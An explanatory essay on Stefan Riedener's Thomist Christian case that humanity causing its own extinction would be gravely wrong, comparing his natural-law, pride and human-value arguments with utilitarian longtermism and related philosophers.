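# Stefan Riedener's Thomist Christian case for reducing existential risk

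## The paper, its question and its Thomist background

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener argues that humanity would do a grave wrong by driving itself extinct, and that Christians therefore have very strong reasons to help reduce the risk. He takes his premises from Thomas Aquinas (about 1225 to 1274), the Dominican friar who joined Aristotle's philosophy to Christian doctrine. Effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and then do it, reach a similar practical conclusion, largely because extinction would prevent many happy lives. Riedener's reasons are that by driving itself extinct, humanity would fail in its God-given purpose, commit the sin of pride and destroy the most valuable part of the physical creation.

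### Author and publication

Riedener is an associate professor at the University of Bergen who works mainly in ethics, on subjects such as forgiveness, special relationships and how to act when unsure which moral view is right. He wrote the paper while at the University of Zurich. He had earlier studied at Oxford when effective altruism was starting there, and he took part in the movement but grew uneasy with it. In an interview for the University of Bergen's *Stefan Riedener wins Young Researcher's Prize 2024*, he said that effective altruists try to look at the world from outside, whereas human beings always stand somewhere in particular, with ties to some people and places and not to others. He gave that interview three years after the paper, so it doesn't show what he meant in 2021, but the paper already looks for a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on adding up everyone's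 welfare from a detached standpoint.

Riedener presented the work in late summer 2019 at a University of Fribourg workshop called "Religious Perspectives on Effective Altruism". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 December 2020 and published it as Working Paper 1-2021. A revised version, *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (2022), is a chapter in the open-access book *Effective Altruism and Religion*, published by Nomos. The book's editors, Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer (2022), cite a survey in which 86 percent of the movement's members called themselves non-religious, agnostic or atheist, and they could find only a handful of academic articles on effective altruism and faith. A review for Christian economists pointed out that the book has little on the long-term future. Riedener's is the only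 chapter whose main subject is extinction.

Both versions have the same thesis, the same three arguments and mostly the same sentences, but some of the changes matter. In the working paper, Riedener uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In the chapter, *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective*, he uses a definition from Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism. Ord defines an existential risk as anything that threatens to destroy "humanity's long-term potential", meaning all the desirable futures still open to us. A collapse that permanently locked humanity into medieval technology would qualify under either definition. The two definitions could lead to different verdicts if machines replaced us, since intelligent life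 that began on Earth might then continue without any human beings.

The chapter also adds a footnote on an objection that the working paper doesn't address. It is natural for a person to die, and natural law, as commonly understood, doesn't require anyone to prolong life at all costs, so why would it require a species to? Riedener replies that species don't age and seem to have no built-in endpoint. He adds that he is concerned only with extinction that humans cause, and that there is nothing unnatural about guarding against that. The second reply is better, because nearly every species that has ever lived has died out, and a defender of natural law would have to explain why the lack of ageing answers the objection.

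His ending is different too. In both versions he suggests that people without Christian faith could accept some form of his arguments, but he names a secular ally, Immanuel Kant, only in the chapter. For Kant, human beings are the only ends in themselves among material creatures, and they have a duty to cultivate their natural powers. On this view, we would owe humility to our own dignity and not to God. The remaining changes are smaller. Riedener adds a passage from the Book of Esther on providence, and he now says that his co-editor Dominic Roser contradicts him on that subject, whereas earlier he was unsure whether Roser did. He also drops a remark that he finds it more likely that Christian love is about making people happy than about creating happy people.

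### The calculation behind the usual case

Riedener begins with the consequentialist case for preventing extinction, that is, the case from the value of outcomes. He compares two futures. In the first, which he calls Extinction, humanity dies out this century. In the second, Survival (renamed Flourishing in the chapter), it lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. The number of future lives follows directly:

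10⁹ years × 10¹⁰ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

That is 100 million billion. Now suppose that some measure makes Survival more likely, at the expense of Extinction, by one millionth of a percentage point. As a probability this is 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁷ lives = 10⁹ lives

So for a utilitarian who adds up expected welfare, the tiny change is worth as much as saving a billion lives for certain. Riedener doesn't think the scenario is far-fetched. He cites estimates that the Earth can sustain at least 10 billion people and will stay habitable for another 1.75 billion years. The conclusion also doesn't depend on humanity lasting the full billion years. If humanity lasted only a million, the same tiny change in probability would still be worth as much as saving a million lives.

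In this sum, Riedener sets animals aside and compares only two futures, though reducing the probability of extinction might make a poor or miserable future more likely instead of a splendid one. A much bigger assumption is that creating a happy person counts for as much as saving an existing one. Total utilitarians accept this because they think the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. Critical-level utilitarians largely accept it too. They count a new life as a gain only if it goes better than a set threshold, as the very good lives in Survival presumably would. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) include both groups among those who think the lost future lives vastly outweigh extinction's other harms. Average utilitarians, who care how well lives go on average and not how many there are, get no such result from the multiplication. Riedener attributes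 it to "standard utilitarianism" in the working paper and, more carefully, to "standard hedonistic total utilitarianism" in the chapter.

Many philosophers reject the assumption. Owen Clifton, in a paper abstract posted by Queen's University, calls the utilitarian view dominant but reports the common reply that we have reason to make existing people happy, not to create more happy people. He also mentions that a big enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so a utilitarian who counts only the total can't explain why losing the utopia would be terrible and losing the dystopia would not. Anyone who accepts these objections has reason to look for another account of why extinction is bad, such as Riedener's.

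Effective altruism doesn't officially depend on the sum either. Its definition leaves open what the good is and what other duties people have. In the same volume as Riedener's chapter, the philosopher Calvin Baker follows the account of William MacAskill, another co-founder. On this account, effective altruists first work out how to do the most good with limited resources, without violating constraints such as human rights, and then act on their findings. But most effective altruists give a lot of weight to expected welfare, impartially counted, which makes the 10¹⁷ lives hard to ignore. Riedener cites a 2018 survey in which leaders of the movement rated work on the far future, such as reducing existential risk, 33 times more effective than work on poverty. Many effective altruists have become longtermists, who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority. Roser and colleagues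 give a stronger definition, on which longtermists think a good long-term trajectory is what matters most today.

Riedener's figures for the chance of extinction over roughly the next hundred years are now mostly of historical interest: 19 percent from an informal poll of risk experts in 2008, 9.5 percent as an assumption in the British government's 2006 Stern Review of climate economics, and 5 to 10 percent from a 2015 report on climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, which also counted events that might cause only a collapse of civilisation. A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent. Which figure is right makes little difference to the calculation, because it depends on how much we can change the probability, not on its starting value.

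### What the paper covers

Riedener thinks there is no single Christian moral doctrine, so he doesn't claim to speak for Christian ethics as such. He starts from Aquinas, one of its most elaborate and influential sources, and then tries to show that the argument survives when Christians drop the parts of Aquinas they find unappealing. Aquinas held, for instance, that sex known to be non-reproductive is always wrong. Riedener expects many Christians today to reject that, and argues that they could still accept a looser idea of natural law and find self-inflicted extinction contrary to it. This makes his audience much larger than strict Thomists alone. But his case then has to work with the looser premises, which he can't defend simply by citing Aquinas.

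He also confines himself to what he calls "non-transitionary anthropogenic extinction", in which humanity dies out as a direct consequence of its own actions, before any non-human intelligence has taken its place. A nuclear war that killed everyone would count, but an asteroid strike, a long age of misery that people survived, or a handover to machines would not. He thinks his arguments have implications for the excluded cases and briefly discusses some of them at the end. He suggests that letting an asteroid destroy us might be less grave than destroying ourselves but would still be a moral failure on a large scale.

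Last, Riedener restricts his question to what humanity as a whole ought to do about extinction, and puts aside what any one person ought to do. He admits that the idea of humanity as a single agent may be controversial, but he finds it plausible and thinks Aquinas shares it. According to Aquinas, the duty to have children falls on "the multitude", so some people may stay celibate as long as others carry on the species. By the end, however, Riedener tells Christians that they have strong reasons to donate money and do research, which are things that individuals do. To get from humanity's duty to these individual reasons, he would need a further premise about how a shared duty divides among the people who share it, and he doesn't supply one.

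### Aquinas on law, inclination and sin

Most of the passages Riedener relies on come from the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas's unfinished survey of theology. It has three parts, and the second is divided into two halves, so scholars refer to I, I-II, II-II and III. Each part consists of questions, and each question of articles. An article opens with objections to the view Aquinas will defend. Next comes a short counter-statement, usually from the Bible or a Church Father, then Aquinas's own answer (the body, or "co" for *corpus*), and finally his replies to the objections ("ad 1", "ad 2" and so on). Where a quotation appears in an article matters, because the objections state views that Aquinas goes on to dispute. The remark about the multitude is at II-II q152 a2 ad 1, which means part II-II, question 152, article 2, reply to the first objection. The objector had argued that lifelong virginity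 must be sinful because God told humanity to increase and multiply. Aquinas answers that procreation, unlike eating, is not required of every individual.

Aquinas thought that everything in the universe has an end, meaning a goal or fulfilment. An acorn's end, for example, is to become an oak. In his view, God made things with these ends and directs them, and he calls the plan by which God governs the universe the eternal law (I-II q91 a1). In this life, human beings can't see that plan as it is in God's mind, but they know it from its effects, much as someone who can't look into the sun still knows it by its rays (I-II q93 a2).

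All creatures share in the eternal law through their inclinations towards their proper acts and ends (I-II q91 a2). An inclination here is a tendency that belongs to a thing's nature, not a passing wish or a craving. Animals simply follow their inclinations, but human beings can also understand what theirs aim at and choose accordingly. Aquinas reserves the name "natural law" for this rational way of sharing in God's plan.

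What the natural law contains is the subject of I-II q94 a2. Aquinas starts from the principle that we should do and pursue good and avoid evil. Reason, he says, grasps as good whatever human beings have a natural inclination towards, and he sorts these inclinations into three levels:

- With all substances, human beings share an inclination to preserve their own being, so whatever protects human life belongs to the natural law.
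- With other animals, they share an inclination to sexual intercourse and to the raising of offspring.
- Because they have reason, they are also inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society. Riedener's quotation breaks off before the part about society.

Riedener builds his argument against extinction on the second inclination, which concerns the continuation of the species. The first inclination, toward self-preservation, would not be enough, because it concerns only each thing's own existence, and a species could die out even if every member looked after their own life perfectly well. Riedener later returns to the third inclination for his account of human dignity.

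Interpreters of Aquinas disagree about how an inclination gives rise to a command. Riedener treats inclinations as evidence of what God wants of us, on the grounds that God implanted them. The legal philosopher John Finnis, whose *Natural Law and Natural Rights* Riedener recommends as the classic systematic treatment, instead reads Aquinas as holding that practical reason recognises certain goods directly, without having to infer them from facts about human nature. Riedener's version is easier to follow, but it depends more heavily on belief in a creator and is open to the old objection that we can't derive what we ought to do from what we are like.

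Law is only part of Aquinas's ethics, and most of II-II is about virtues and vices. A virtue is a settled disposition to act well, and someone who has it does the right thing readily. Aquinas follows Augustine in defining sin as an act, word or desire contrary to the eternal law (I-II q71 a6). People can fall short of their end in different ways. The slothful neglect the good they should do, and the lustful let their lower appetites rule them. The proud aim above the place God has given them, and in turning away from God they commit what Aquinas considers the gravest sin (II-II q162 a6).

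## Three reasons why causing our own extinction would be wrong

Riedener asks what would be wrong with causing extinction as such. He therefore sets aside the most obvious objection to a war that killed everyone, that killing people is wrong, because those killings would be wrong even if other people survived to carry on the species. Only the first of his three arguments is about natural law, and he holds that the three are logically independent. A Christian who doubts that our inclinations reveal a divine law, for example, could still think that the universe would be much worse without us.

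### Natural law

The natural-law argument runs as follows:

1. Human beings ought to follow God's plan for them, and they can learn what it is from their natural inclinations.
2. One of these is the inclination to have and raise children, which gives humanity as a whole a duty to continue the species.
3. By driving itself extinct, humanity would fail in this duty and lose any chance of attaining the other parts of its natural end.
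4. Therefore self-inflicted extinction would be a total moral failure of our species.

For the second premise, Riedener also cites Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles* (III.122), which counts the preservation of the species as part of our natural good. Because Aquinas assigns the duty to "the multitude", a celibate person doesn't violate it, but humanity as a whole would if nobody had children. Riedener calls this failure collective, comprehensive and irreversible. The whole species would have failed, not just some bad members. It would have failed in every respect, since we have to be alive to pursue any good in this life, and it could never try again.

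"Comprehensive" seems too strong. Someone who dies at eighty after a good life hasn't failed at everything. Similarly, extinction would stop humanity from raising children, studying nature and worshipping God, but it wouldn't undo the thousands of years we had already spent doing so.

Riedener's looser version of natural law allows more kinds of good life. As he reads Aquinas, only the contemplation of truth can justify a life without children. Riedener would count athletic, social and emotional goods as equally part of the human end, and he suggests that bonding may be a proper function of sex, as it seems to be among many animals. This is plausible, but if each of us may give up having children for the sake of so many other goods, it is less obvious why it would be wrong for all of us to do so. Riedener's best answer is probably that every other human good depends on there being people.

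Christians haven't always agreed that there must be more people. Riedener concedes in a footnote that Paul seems to think it would be best if everyone were celibate (1 Corinthians 7:7), and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil. The Cathars' view is only a minor problem for his argument, since the Church condemned them as heretics and Aquinas's own order began as a mission to win them back. Paul also says in the same chapter that the time is short, so he may not have meant his advice for people living many centuries later.

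Augustine is harder to explain away. In *On the Good of Marriage*, he responds to people who ask how the human race would survive if everybody abstained from sex. He wishes everybody would, provided they did it out of love and sincere faith, because the City of God would fill up sooner and the world would end sooner. Riedener uses Augustine's account of pride in his next argument.

Aquinas, too, thought that human reproduction would one day have served its purpose. In *Question V* of his disputed questions *On the Power of God*, he asks whether the heavens will ever stop turning. In his physics, their motion helps produce new life on earth, including human bodies. He reasons that this motion must serve something more excellent than the heavens, and that rational souls are more excellent than any body. But the motion can't be for the sake of an endless supply of souls, because nothing moves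 towards a goal it can't reach. So the heavens turn to produce a definite number of souls, and they will stop when "the number of the elect", the people God has chosen for salvation, is complete. Aquinas holds this on faith and doesn't think reason can prove it.

The same doctrine appears in *Whether the movement of the heavenly bodies will cease?*, an article in the supplement that Aquinas's followers compiled from an earlier work to complete the *Summa Theologiae*. It states that "the begetting of men will not last for ever". The final chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles* gives a different reason why generation will end, which is that people will no longer be able to die after the last judgement. Aquinas also did not expect the end to be very far off. In the supplement, he rejects one theory about the heavens partly because it implies that the world must last 36,000 years, which he finds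 improbable.

This is a problem for the natural-law argument. If people have children in order to complete a certain number, then humanity does not fail if it stops having them once the number is complete. It would fail only if it stopped too early, and according to *Question V*, nobody except God and Christ knows when the time will come. Aquinas therefore gives us no reason to want the billion years of Riedener's Survival scenario for their own sake.

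A Thomist can reply that although God will end history, we have no licence to end it ourselves. God also knows when each of us will die, yet Aquinas forbids suicide. Since we can't find out whether the number is complete, we can never claim that our duty to continue has lapsed. The article in the supplement fits this reply well, because it attributes the end of generation to God's will rather than to any natural cause. The reply succeeds against anyone who would be indifferent to a nuclear war. But causing our extinction would now be wrong because we had taken a decision that belongs to God, which is the charge of pride. The reply is also less effective against Augustine, whose celibates kill nobody and act out of love for God.

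### Pride

Riedener's second argument is this:

1. People commit the sin of pride when they aim above what God has appointed to them.
2. Decisions about life and death belong to God alone.
3. If we died out through a technology that we couldn't control, we would have overestimated our power, and in effect we would have decided that perhaps millions of billions of people would never live.
4. Therefore such an extinction would be an enormous act of pride.

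The first premise comes from II-II q162, where Aquinas describes pride as a desire for excellence that goes beyond right reason. Examples include prying into things we can't know and expecting to be happy without God's grace. The second premise comes from his case against suicide (II-II q64 a5), where he says that only God may "pronounce sentence of death and life". Riedener therefore argues that if we caused our own extinction, we would have been too confident of our mastery over nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence or biotechnology, and would have made a decision that belongs to God.

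Riedener again offers a milder reading. Aquinas approved of the death penalty and allowed no exceptions to the ban on suicide, and Riedener expects many Christians to disagree with Aquinas on both. He suggests that a person in extreme pain can perhaps end their life out of self-love, and that since God commands us to love ourselves, we could regard God as having authorised it. Aquinas already accepted that Abraham wouldn't have sinned by killing Isaac at God's command. In a footnote, Riedener extends the idea to contraception, which a couple might use out of love for the potential children they couldn't look after properly.

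This concession is riskier than any he makes about natural law. Antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into a life that will contain suffering, could say that humanity should, out of this kind of love, stop having children. Riedener can still condemn an accidental extinction, since nobody causes an accident out of love, but he would find it harder to condemn a peaceful extinction that everyone had agreed to.

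But an accident may not show pride, because pride is a desire and an accident shows only that something went wrong. Aquinas distinguishes the proud, who actively resist God, from people who sin through ignorance or weakness. A biologist who underestimated a virus might just have made a mistake. Two governments might keep their nuclear weapons because they feared each other, without overestimating how well they could control them. If we saw a danger coming and couldn't be bothered to do anything, our sin would look more like sloth, which Riedener treats as a separate failing. Aquinas does say that people who kill through lack of due care are guilty of a sort of homicide, but the claim that they are also guilty of pride is Riedener's inference. His argument works best for developers who knew that their technology might kill everyone and went ahead because they were sure they could manage it.

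It is also unclear whose pride this would be. Many people can share a duty, but pride is a state of someone's will, and if a few engineers destroyed the world, almost everybody else would be their victim. In *'Humanity'* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that people tend to use the word "humanity" almost as if it named a corporate entity, independent of its members. Aquinas has a model for guilt on this scale, but it depends on descent, and we aren't descended from the engineers. He says that all of Adam's descendants can be considered as one man (I-II q81 a1), and so they share in the guilt of Adam's first sin, which he thinks was pride. It might be safer for Riedener to say that some people's pride would have led to extinction, and that the rest of us would have been at fault so far as we had encouraged them or let them carry on.

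Riedener also goes beyond Aquinas, who is writing about killing. He adds, with a brief "I take it", that actively preventing someone from coming into existence usurps God's power too. This addition matters because without it the only decision about life and death would be the killing of those alive at the time, which he has already set aside as not specific to extinction. Yet nobody passes a sentence of death on someone who never exists. The addition also makes contraception suspect, and Riedener notes that the Catholic Church has used this same argument against it.

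Contractualists would reject the addition. In their view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and people who will never exist can't reject anything. Finneron-Burns (2017) argues on this basis in *What's wrong with human extinction?* that extinction can be wrong because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it causes existing people. She doesn't accept that it can be wrong because future people would never be born, or because rational life and civilisation would be lost. If she is right about rational life, Riedener's remaining argument fails too.

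### The value of humanity

That argument concerns what the universe would lose:

1. Among bodily creatures, only human beings have intellect, and so only they bear God's image.
2. This gives them a kind of value that nothing else in the physical world has.
3. If humanity died out before any other intelligence had taken its place, nothing in the physical world would have that value.
4. Therefore our extinction would destroy the most valuable part of the physical creation, and the loss would be one of kind and not only of degree.

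Aquinas restricts God's image to creatures with intellect (I q93 a2), which are humans and the bodiless angels. He also thinks that this dignity made it fitting for Christ to become human rather than some other animal (III q4 a1), and that the universe owes its perfection to the variety of goods in it (I q47). Riedener imagines a world whose only inhabitant is a lizard feeling a tinge of pleasure in the sun. A standard utilitarian thinks that a world full of flourishing societies is better only because it has more of the same good, whereas for Aquinas it has a kind of good that no number of contented lizards could supply.

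Aquinas went much further. He thought that everything else in the physical world exists for our sake, and that a man who kills his neighbour's ox wrongs only the neighbour. Riedener hopes Christians will reject this. He says they can think of themselves as loving guardians of animals and the natural world and still believe that human beings have special value.

A strict Thomist has a reason to think the loss is smaller than Riedener suggests. According to Aquinas, human souls don't perish, and the dead will get their bodies back at the resurrection, so everyone who had ever lived would still bear God's image after we died out. In *Question V*, Aquinas distinguishes the first perfection of the universe, which consists in its main parts and the various species, from its final perfection, when the ranks of the blessed are full. Extinction would spoil the first perfection for a time, but it would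 affect the final one only if the ranks were not yet full. Riedener mentions the belief that we will always live on in some form, but leaves it for another occasion. He also assumes that there is no intelligent life on other planets. If there is, God's image would survive in the physical world without us.

Secular philosophers have also looked for a value in humanity beyond the happiness of future people. Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we should sustain humanity because it has "final value", meaning value for its own sake. He compares it with great works of art and wonders of nature, which we don't properly appreciate unless we are disposed to preserve them. This is close to Riedener's third argument, but it appeals to appreciation rather than to God's image.

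Jonathan Knutzen, in *Unfinished Business* (2023), thinks instead that extinction would be bad partly because it would interrupt projects that have a goal, such as the attempt to understand nature. He compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they don't live to see. He excludes art because it has no end point. He would find it meaningful for our descendants to discover a unified theory of physics even if it did nothing for their welfare. Knutzen accepts that this reason to avoid extinction would disappear if humanity ever finished all such projects, so he offers it as only part of the explanation. His view resembles Aquinas's doctrine of the elect in that both hold that there is work to be completed over the course of history. But Knutzen's view doesn't require a cosmic purpose, and we would know more about how the work was going.

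James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against all views on which humanity has some value beyond the welfare of future people. He discusses Frick by name, though not Riedener or Knutzen. Suppose humanity could either continue indefinitely with only miserable lives or die out peacefully as people stopped having children. Fanciullo thinks we should clearly prefer extinction, and he expects his opponents to agree. So enough misery can outweigh whatever extra value humanity has, and he then asks how much misery that would take.

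To see the difficulty, suppose that each future life is either barely worth living, and counts as +1, or barely not worth living, and counts as −1. Start with equal numbers of both, so that total welfare is zero, and turn the good lives into bad ones one at a time. Each change lowers the total by 2. If humanity's existence adds an extra value V, then after k changes:

survival is better than extinction only if V > 2k

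If the extra value V is so small that a single change cancels it, it hardly matters. If V is larger, the verdict will flip at some later point, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to say where. He considers the reply that survival and extinction might be only roughly comparable, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, though they weren't exactly equal. But survival would still become definitely worse at some point, and he thinks any choice of that point would be arbitrary too. Counting only welfare gives a clear answer every time. Fanciullo admits that this doesn't prove the extra value unreal, since there may be a fact about its weight that we can't discover.

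A Thomist could answer that no amount of misery can outweigh the worth of beings made in God's image. Fanciullo briefly dismisses such "absolute" value as grossly extreme, but Aquinas gives it some support. In *Question V*, he says that in one sense it is better for the damned to exist than not to exist, because existence includes a greater good, but in another sense non-existence would be better, because it is free of evil. A Thomist who relied only on the first sense would have to prefer endless misery on earth to a last generation without children, which few people will want to do.

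A more promising reply is that the charge of arbitrariness applies to anyone who values more than one thing. People who value both honesty and happiness can't say exactly how much happiness would justify a lie, but that is a poor reason to stop valuing honesty. Riedener also wants to show that we mustn't destroy humanity, and we can know that without putting a number on humanity's value. The miserable future is the more serious challenge. Riedener compares extinction with a future of very good lives, so he never has to say whether humanity's value would still be a reason to go on if all the lives were bad.

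### The arguments without God

When Riedener restates his case for people without faith, he says the core of the first two arguments is perfectionism, here meaning the view that we have a role to fulfil in the scheme of things and limits to respect. The core of the third is that humanity has a special value. He sees behind both ideas a mixed feeling that something is greater than us and that we are nevertheless "quite great indeed".

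The argument from human value needs the least change to work without God, since Frick already defends something similar, but its defenders must then answer Fanciullo's objections without drawing on Aquinas. A secular natural-law argument has the advantage that there is no fixed number of the elect for us to complete, but it is no longer clear why we should obey our inclinations. Evolution has no intentions, and it gave us urges we do well to resist as well as the urge to reproduce. The argument from pride loses the most. If no God has reserved decisions about life and death, we can't usurp them. We would still have been conceited and reckless about our own inventions, and those are serious faults, but a utilitarian can condemn them just as easily.

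## A duty of due care, compared with the longtermist duty to do good

Riedener takes seriously two objections to the idea that, if humanity would do a grave wrong by driving itself extinct, people today must act to prevent it. The first is that nobody is trying to end the world, and the second is that many people need help now. His answers lead him to a different kind of duty from the longtermist one, closer to the duty to drive carefully than to the duty to give to charity.

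### Harm that nobody intends

One objection relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that we may sometimes cause an evil we foresee, but may never intend it. Its usual source is Aquinas's article on killing in self-defence (II-II q64 a7), although interpreters disagree about whether he meant to state a general principle there. Aquinas observes that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention", so the act can be lawful. In the same way, engineers who build a dangerous technology to cure diseases intend only the cures.

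Riedener calls this objection a non-starter, because a good intention is only one of the conditions. He takes three others from the article: how good we expect the intended effect to be, how bad the foreseen effect would be, and whether there is a safer way to achieve the same good. He grants that risky technologies could bring important goods. But research, peace agreements and safety work would reduce the danger with little loss of those benefits, so he thinks we are obliged to pursue them. He compares carrying on as we are to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting, which is wrong even though the driver has nothing against the pedestrians.

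Aquinas's own test is narrower. A defender acts unlawfully if he uses "more than necessary violence", and this is what Aquinas means by an act out of proportion to its end. He compares the force used with the force needed and doesn't weigh good results against bad ones, so Riedener finds two tests in a text that contains only one. Aquinas also says that we are bound to take more care of our own life than of another's, which supports a man defending himself but not a company whose product endangers bystanders.

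The next article, on killing by chance (q64 a8), fits the engineers better. Aquinas says that chance events as such aren't sins, because a sin has to be voluntary. But someone who fails to remove a danger that he ought to remove is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". This can happen even in a lawful occupation if he doesn't take due care. Aquinas mentions the biblical Lamech, who in Jewish tradition mistook a man for a wild beast and killed him. Lamech was guilty because he hadn't been careful enough.

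In this article, though, the careless person is guilty of homicide only if somebody dies, whereas a duty to reduce risks has to apply beforehand. Riedener could have supported such a duty with another article, *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice?* (I-II q20 a5). There Aquinas says that people show a more disordered will if they go ahead with an act despite foreseeing that many evils may follow from it. This applies equally to the speeding driver who happens to hit nobody.

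### Consequences that seldom follow

In the same article, Aquinas says that foreseen consequences always make an act better or worse. Unforeseen consequences do so if they follow from the nature of the act and in most cases, but not if they follow "by accident and seldom". This raises a difficulty, which Riedener discusses in a footnote. He takes "foreseen" to mean known for certain, and nobody knows for certain that artificial intelligence, say, will kill us all. Extinction would then count as unforeseen, and if it were also unlikely, Aquinas would have to ignore it when judging the act.

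Riedener replies that Aquinas can't be right about this, because throwing stones off a cliff would be wrong even if it killed a passer-by only 5 percent of the time. Aquinas had no concept of expected value, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Riedener thinks we should now interpret the doctrine in terms of expected value or something like it.

Riedener is right about the stones, but he probably doesn't need to correct Aquinas, whose sentence about foresight concerns evils that *may* follow. People who throw stones when they know there is a path below have foreseen that they may kill someone, so they can't claim the exemption for rare accidents. A hiker who dislodges a stone on what looks like an empty mountain perhaps can. Governments with nuclear weapons are more like the stone-throwers, because they have had plenty of warning.

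Aquinas also thought the amount of unintended harm matters. In *Whether sin is aggravated by reason of its causing more harm?* (I-II q73 a8), he imagines a man who tramples a field of crops on his way to commit fornication. The man doesn't want to damage the crops, but the more he knowingly damages, the worse his sin. In *Whether caution should be reckoned a part of prudence?* (II-II q49 a8), Aquinas says nobody can take precautions against every danger too rare to anticipate, but prudent people can prepare to suffer less when one occurs. That would be a good reason to build shelters and develop emergency food sources, both of which Riedener recommends.

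Aquinas has no way to say how much worse a 5 percent risk is than a 1 percent risk. Expected value provides one, but it is also the longtermists' main tool. If Riedener uses it, he has to explain why he doesn't end up making the same calculations they do.

### Neighbours near and far

The other objection is that charity begins with the people near us. Jesus's model of love is the Good Samaritan, who helped a wounded man he found by the road, and Aquinas says that in caritas, the Christian virtue of love, we should love those closest to us more. This view has modern defenders. In one of the University of Oxford's *Wilde Lectures in Natural and Comparative Religion*, the lecturer estimates that the Samaritan spent about a week's wages at the inn, money that could have made the road safer for many other travellers. The lecturer still defends him and argues that proximity should play a role in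 giving.

Riedener accepts that caritas may be partial, but he regards avoiding extinction as a perfect negative duty, a strict duty not to do a certain thing, rather than a matter of caritas. If it is wrong to do something that will kill a person next month, it is just as wrong to do something that will kill a person in a thousand years. Doing good elsewhere does not make up for breaking such a duty, so a lecturer who gives half her salary to famine relief still may not speed over a crossing. Helping the poor, by contrast, is an imperfect duty, which leaves open how much to do and for whom. Riedener concludes that Christians have reason to reduce the risk of extinction even if this leaves them with considerably less for traditional charity.

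Jakub Synowiec keeps to the language of love in *Who is My Neighbour?* (2022), his chapter in the volume edited by Roser and colleagues. On the less demanding of his two readings of the parable, our neighbours are the human beings we can personally affect. Modern wealth, communications and research on aid mean that this now includes everyone alive. It doesn't include people in the far future, because we can't identify them or tell what they will need. Synowiec asks us to imagine great-grandparents who made sacrifices to preserve their mud hut for us, and says that people in 2200 might likewise prefer virtual reality and have no interest in the Alps.

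Still, future people can't need anything unless they exist. Synowiec therefore thinks that we can *be* neighbours to them, even though they aren't our neighbours, by preventing human-caused extinction and by making sure that they will have a church to lead them to salvation. Summaries of the chapter disagree about his view. The editors, Roser and colleagues, report in their introduction that he thinks we have neither the knowledge nor the power to treat far-future people as neighbours, whereas the review for Christian economists says he thinks we can be neighbours to them by preventing extinction. Synowiec writes something close to the editors' version when he announces his argument, but his conclusion agrees with the review. He doesn't go as far as the longtermists, because he finds no basis in the parable for reorganising our lives out of love for the far future.

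Synowiec also compares people who add to the danger of extinction with the robbers who attacked the traveller. This fits Riedener's argument better than the comparison with the Samaritan does. The robbers broke a negative duty, and nobody would excuse them just because their victim was a stranger.

### The two duties side by side

The table sets Riedener's duty beside the utilitarian form of longtermism.

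| | Utilitarian longtermism | Riedener's Thomist duty |
|---|---|---|
| Why extinction matters | It would prevent an immense amount of future welfare | It would violate natural law, show pride and destroy something of special value |
| Numbers of future people | They largely determine how important the task is | They make the wrong greater, but it would be grave even with a short future |
| Poverty relief | It competes with risk reduction on equal terms | It can't make up for neglecting the duty |
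| Means | Whatever has the best results | No killing, lying or stealing |
| Natural extinction | As bad as self-caused extinction | Perhaps less grave to allow, but still a serious failure |
| Creating happy people | A reason to prevent extinction | Not needed for the argument |

The difference over means has few practical consequences at present. Riedener says a utilitarian should presumably kill an innocent scientist if that would reduce the risk, whereas a Thomist may never do so, but the measures people actually propose are things like research and diplomacy. Natural extinction is a harder problem for him. He lists asteroid defence among the measures worth promoting, but a duty not to cause extinction can't require us to deflect an asteroid, since we don't cause asteroid strikes. To justify asteroid defence, he has to return to humanity's positive natural-law duty to preserve the species,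 and he hasn't shown that this duty too takes priority over helping the poor.

### A risk of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a medical technology would save 20 million lives but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. A safer version would take longer to develop and so save only 19 million lives, but it would reduce the chance of extinction to 1 in a million.

A utilitarian needs to know how many future lives are at stake. If the answer is the 10¹⁷ lives of Riedener's Survival scenario, the faster version has an expected cost of 10¹³ lives and even the safer one costs 10¹¹. But David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that such figures ignore background risk, the chance that something else will destroy us later. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the number of centuries we can expect to survive is:

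(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20 percent, that is only 4 centuries, and if it is 1 percent, 99 centuries. Assuming 10 billion lives per century, the expected losses are as follows.

| Assumption about the future | Lives lost, faster version | Lives lost, safer version | Utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ lives | 10 trillion | 100 billion | Reject both |
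| 1 percent risk each century | 99 million | 1 million | Accept only the safer one |
| 20 percent risk each century | 4 million | 40,000 | Accept either, prefer the safer one |

The utilitarian's verdict thus depends on a guess about the distant future, and it would also change if the technology protected us from other causes of extinction. A Thomist can rule out the faster version without that guess. The developers have a good intention, but the extra risk isn't necessary, because they could achieve nearly all of the good with a hundredth of the danger. In cases like this, Riedener's approach is simpler and probably more reliable.

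If there is no safer version, the risk is necessary for the benefit, and the only test left is Riedener's proportion between the good and the evil. He doesn't say how to weigh a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction against 20 million lives. If he uses expected value, he needs a number for how bad extinction would be, and he faces the same problem as the longtermists.

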